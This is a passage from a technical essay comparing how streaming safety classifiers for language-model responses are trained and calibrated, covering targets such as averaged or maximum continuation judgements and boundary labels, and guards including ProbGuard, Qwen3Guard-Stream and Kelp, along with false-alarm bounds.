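Kavumba and colleagues also tried other ways to combine the 16 judgements into a target. As with other soft labels, the ideal score is the average target for the prefix. If each judgement is 0 or 1 and the continuations are independent, taking the maximum of the judgements makes the ideal score the chance that at least one of the 16 continuations is harmful, 1 − (1 − η)¹⁶, where η is now the chance that a single continuation is harmful. Taking the minimum makes it the chance that all 16 are harmful, η¹⁶.

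| Chance of a harmful continuation | Mean | Median | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

The median behaves like a majority vote, so it mostly indicates whether the chance is above or below one half. The maximum also depends on how many continuations are sampled. A prefix with a chance of 0.1 would score 0.81 with 16 continuations and 0.34 with four.

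The measured results follow the same pattern. The timing test used 813 harmful responses in which people had marked the sentence where the harm begins. A stop counted as on time if it came before the end of that sentence. False positives were measured on a separate set of harmless responses that share vocabulary with harmful ones.

| Target | On time | Late | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
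| Mean | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Median | 90.1% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Maximum | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Minimum | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Training on the maximum raised timely stops by 2.5 percentage points and false positives by 2.3 points. It also had the lowest average F1 on six response benchmarks, 79.0 compared with 81.9 for training on the mean.

Changing the threshold could have much the same effect as changing the target, because the ideal score under the maximum rises with the chance of harm and so ranks prefixes in the same order as the mean. A threshold of 0.5 on the maximum corresponds to 0.04 on the mean, and 0.5 on the minimum corresponds to 0.96. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the maximum is better for early stopping. Showing that would require lowering the threshold of the model trained on the mean until both models had the same false-positive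 rate. The mean is the more convenient target in any case, because the developer can change the threshold and still read the score as a probability.

### Measuring a forecast against its targets

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) forecasts harm from the first few tokens of a response. The model that wrote those tokens generates 16 continuations, and ProbGuard trains on the share that a judge labels unsafe. This makes its target closer to the true chance that this model will complete the response unsafely. Its input is the request and the model's probabilities for the 50 most likely tokens at each step, not just the tokens the model wrote.

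Huang and colleagues measured calibration after ten tokens, on responses from three language models to three sets of prompts. Averaged over the nine combinations, ProbGuard had a Brier score of 0.029 and an ECE of 0.037. The best of the 13 earlier methods, Qwen3Guard-Stream, had 0.142 and 0.131. (Huang and colleagues describe ProbGuard as best calibrated in all nine combinations, but in one of them another method had a slightly lower ECE, 0.094 against 0.099.)

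The Brier score here is the squared difference between the score and the share of unsafe continuations, not between the score and a 0-or-1 outcome, which is why it can be so low. Even a perfect forecast has a positive loss on 0-or-1 outcomes (0.21 for the request with η = 0.3), but its loss on this measure would be near zero. It wouldn't be exactly zero, because 16 continuations give only a rough estimate. When Huang and colleagues compared such estimates with ones based on 128 continuations, the root-mean-square difference was 0.07, which accounts for about 0.005 of the loss. ProbGuard's loss on the same model and prompts was 0.014, so its typical error was about 0.1.

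The targets also include the judge's mistakes, which the measurement can't detect. On one test set, the judge called 5.8 per cent of harmless responses unsafe and missed 5.6 per cent of unsafe ones. If those rates held for every prefix, a prefix with a true 0.01 chance of leading to an unsafe response would have an average target of 0.067. If ProbGuard matched that target exactly, it would overstate the risk almost sevenfold.

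The comparison is also unfair to Qwen3Guard-Stream, which its developers trained to detect harm that has already appeared. The first ten tokens of a response usually contain none. A perfect detector of existing harm would give most of these prefixes a score of 0, and its ECE would equal the share of continuations that turn harmful later. On Gemma 2's responses to one set of prompts, Qwen3Guard-Stream had an ECE of 0.009, close to ProbGuard's 0.007. Those responses probably almost never turned harmful, in which case a score near 0 is accurate for both existing and future harm.

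Huang and colleagues attribute ProbGuard's calibration to the token probabilities it reads. But a version that read only the tokens did nearly as well on the language model it was trained on, with a slightly worse Brier score (0.016 instead of 0.014) and a better ECE. The probabilities helped more when the guard was used on a different language model. Most of the advantage over earlier guards therefore seems to come from the training target.

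### Labelling the point where harm begins

Qwen3Guard-Stream is trained for boundary detection, with a label for each position. According to Kavumba and colleagues, the training data marks the earliest token at which the response becomes unsafe. Every earlier prefix is labeled "safe", and that token and all later ones are labeled "unsafe" or "controversial". In the example, the opening is safe in both kinds of response, so its ideal score is 0, as it is under the softmax-weighted loss. Boundary labels also determine when the score should rise, which the softmax-weighted loss does not.

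Marking the boundary takes a lot of computation, and its position depends on the procedure used. According to Kavumba and colleagues, that procedure samples continuations and has a model judge them. If it places the boundary where most continuations turn harmful, the label is a forecast converted to yes or no at a threshold, and the two approaches differ less than they seem to.

Some evidence suggests that boundary detectors act before the harm is explicit. In *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked the first explicitly harmful token in 300 responses. Qwen3Guard-Stream and another guard trained on token labels tended to stop the responses well before that token. Fang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to alarming keywords. They may be right, but all the marked responses did become harmful, so the early stops could equally be correct forecasts. Counting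 early stops on responses that begin the same way but stay harmless would distinguish the two explanations.

The other guard in that test, the Streaming Content Monitor, uses a different kind of label. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, had a language model mark harmful sentences, then labelled only the nouns, verbs and other content words in them as harmful. A classifier that predicted these labels perfectly would therefore score 0 at every "of" and "the" in a harmful sentence. These drops matter little to the system, which stops a response only after a set number of tokens have scored as harmful, but they mean that a single token's score doesn't measure how risky the response is. Training also uses the whole-response label, through a second score for the complete text and a term that penalises calling a response harmful when none of its tokens are.

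Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, avoid token labels by assuming that responses start harmless. Kelp is a small network that reads the guarded model's internal activations. Its loss labels the first ten tokens of every response harmless and gives the last ten the label of the whole response. Two further terms apply to all the scores. One penalises every change from token to token, and the other is meant to penalise falls in the score. (The printed formula seems to penalise rises, which is presumably a slip.)

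In the example, the opening is ten tokens long, so its ideal score is 0. For a longer opening, the two penalties give the same result. In a harmful response, the score has to rise at some point, and the loss penalises an early rise no more than a late one. In a harmless response, a score that rose during the opening would have to fall again, and the loss penalises both the rise and the fall. The loss is therefore lowest when the score stays at its low starting value throughout the opening, even if harm usually follows. Assuming a harmless start is risky, however, because in the timing test used for StreamGuard, 91 per cent of the responses had their first harmful sentence at the very beginning.

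Kelp's results suggest that the loss alone can't make a classifier keep its score low through the opening of a response and high after the harm has begun. The results are F1 scores, with a response counted as flagged if any one of its tokens is flagged. On one set of prompts, switching a simple probe to Kelp's loss lowered F1 from 0.50 to 0.41, while the same switch raised it from 0.51 to 0.83 for a network that carries a memory from token to token. The simple probe sees one position at a time, so it may be unable to produce this pattern of scores with any loss.

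### Early stops and false alarms

The next table compares the ideal scores for a harmless ten-token opening at different chances of a harmful ending, assuming that 90 tokens follow and that the harm is recognisable once it appears.

| Training target | 1% turn harmful | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response label at every position | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Running maximum | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
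| Softmax-weighted loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of sampled continuations | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Highest of 16 sampled continuations | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boundary labels | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer wants to stop a response before any harm reaches the user, she needs a score that can rise during the opening. When the chance of eventual harm is 50 per cent, a classifier that scores that chance and has a threshold of 0.4 stops every response in time, but half the stops are false alarms. With a threshold of 0.6, it stops nothing until the ending. An ideal classifier that scores only harm already present has no false alarms on these responses, but it can't act until the model has written at least one harmful token. A system that holds back a few tokens before displaying them can still keep that token from the user.

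A forecast allows some control over false alarms. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, use the fact that the true chance of eventual harm is a martingale, which means that its expected next value always equals its present value. New text moves the chance up or down, but not in a direction anyone could predict. It follows that, if a response starts with a chance h₀ of turning harmful, the share of harmless responses whose score ever reaches a threshold h is at most

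(1 − h)/h · h₀/(1 − h₀).

For a request with h₀ = 0.01, a threshold of 0.5 stops at most about 1 per cent of harmless responses, and a threshold of 0.9 stops at most about 0.1 per cent. These limits hold for responses of any length, even though a longer response gives the score more chances to cross the threshold. They apply only if the score is the true probability. When a network estimates the score, Einbinder and colleagues instead use held-out safe responses to set the threshold.

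In principle, the chance of eventual harm is the more useful score. A high threshold on it gives few false alarms, and a low one stops responses early, whereas a score that ignores the future can't be turned into a forecast afterwards. But the chance of eventual harm depends on the model that writes the response. When the developer replaces that model with one that refuses more often, every forecast becomes too high, even though the prefixes haven't changed. Whether a prefix already contains harm depends only on the text and the policy, so a score that estimates this should be less affected by the change.

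The experiments don't settle the choice. Cunningham and colleagues found that a loss aimed at harm already present beat ordinary cross-entropy on the same probe, at a very low false-positive rate. At the largest model size, StreamGuard's forecasts beat Qwen3Guard-Stream's boundary detection, with 92.6 per cent of stops on time against 89.9 per cent and almost the same false-positive rate. At the middle size, StreamGuard did 1.4 points better, but its false-positive rate was 1.1 points higher. The two guards also differ in their base models and training data. The timing test contains only harmful responses, so a guard that stopped every response at the first token would get a perfect result.

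I expect a score for harm already present to be the safer default for a general assistant, where almost all responses are harmless and a single harmful sentence rarely does much damage. Forecasting harm makes more sense where even a short harmful passage is dangerous and the developer can regularly collect new continuations from the model she is guarding.

A developer who doesn't know a streaming classifier's training loss can get a first indication of what its scores estimate from unlabelled responses that no guard has cut short. She averages the scores after ten tokens and again after a hundred, keeping the last score of any response that has already ended. If the score is the chance of eventual harm, the two averages should be about equal because of the martingale property. In the example, both would be 0.5. For a score that tracks harm already present, the average would rise from 0 to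 0.5, and for the running maximum it would rise from 0.09 to 0.55. Equal averages don't prove that the forecasts are good, since a classifier that gave every prefix the same score would also produce them.
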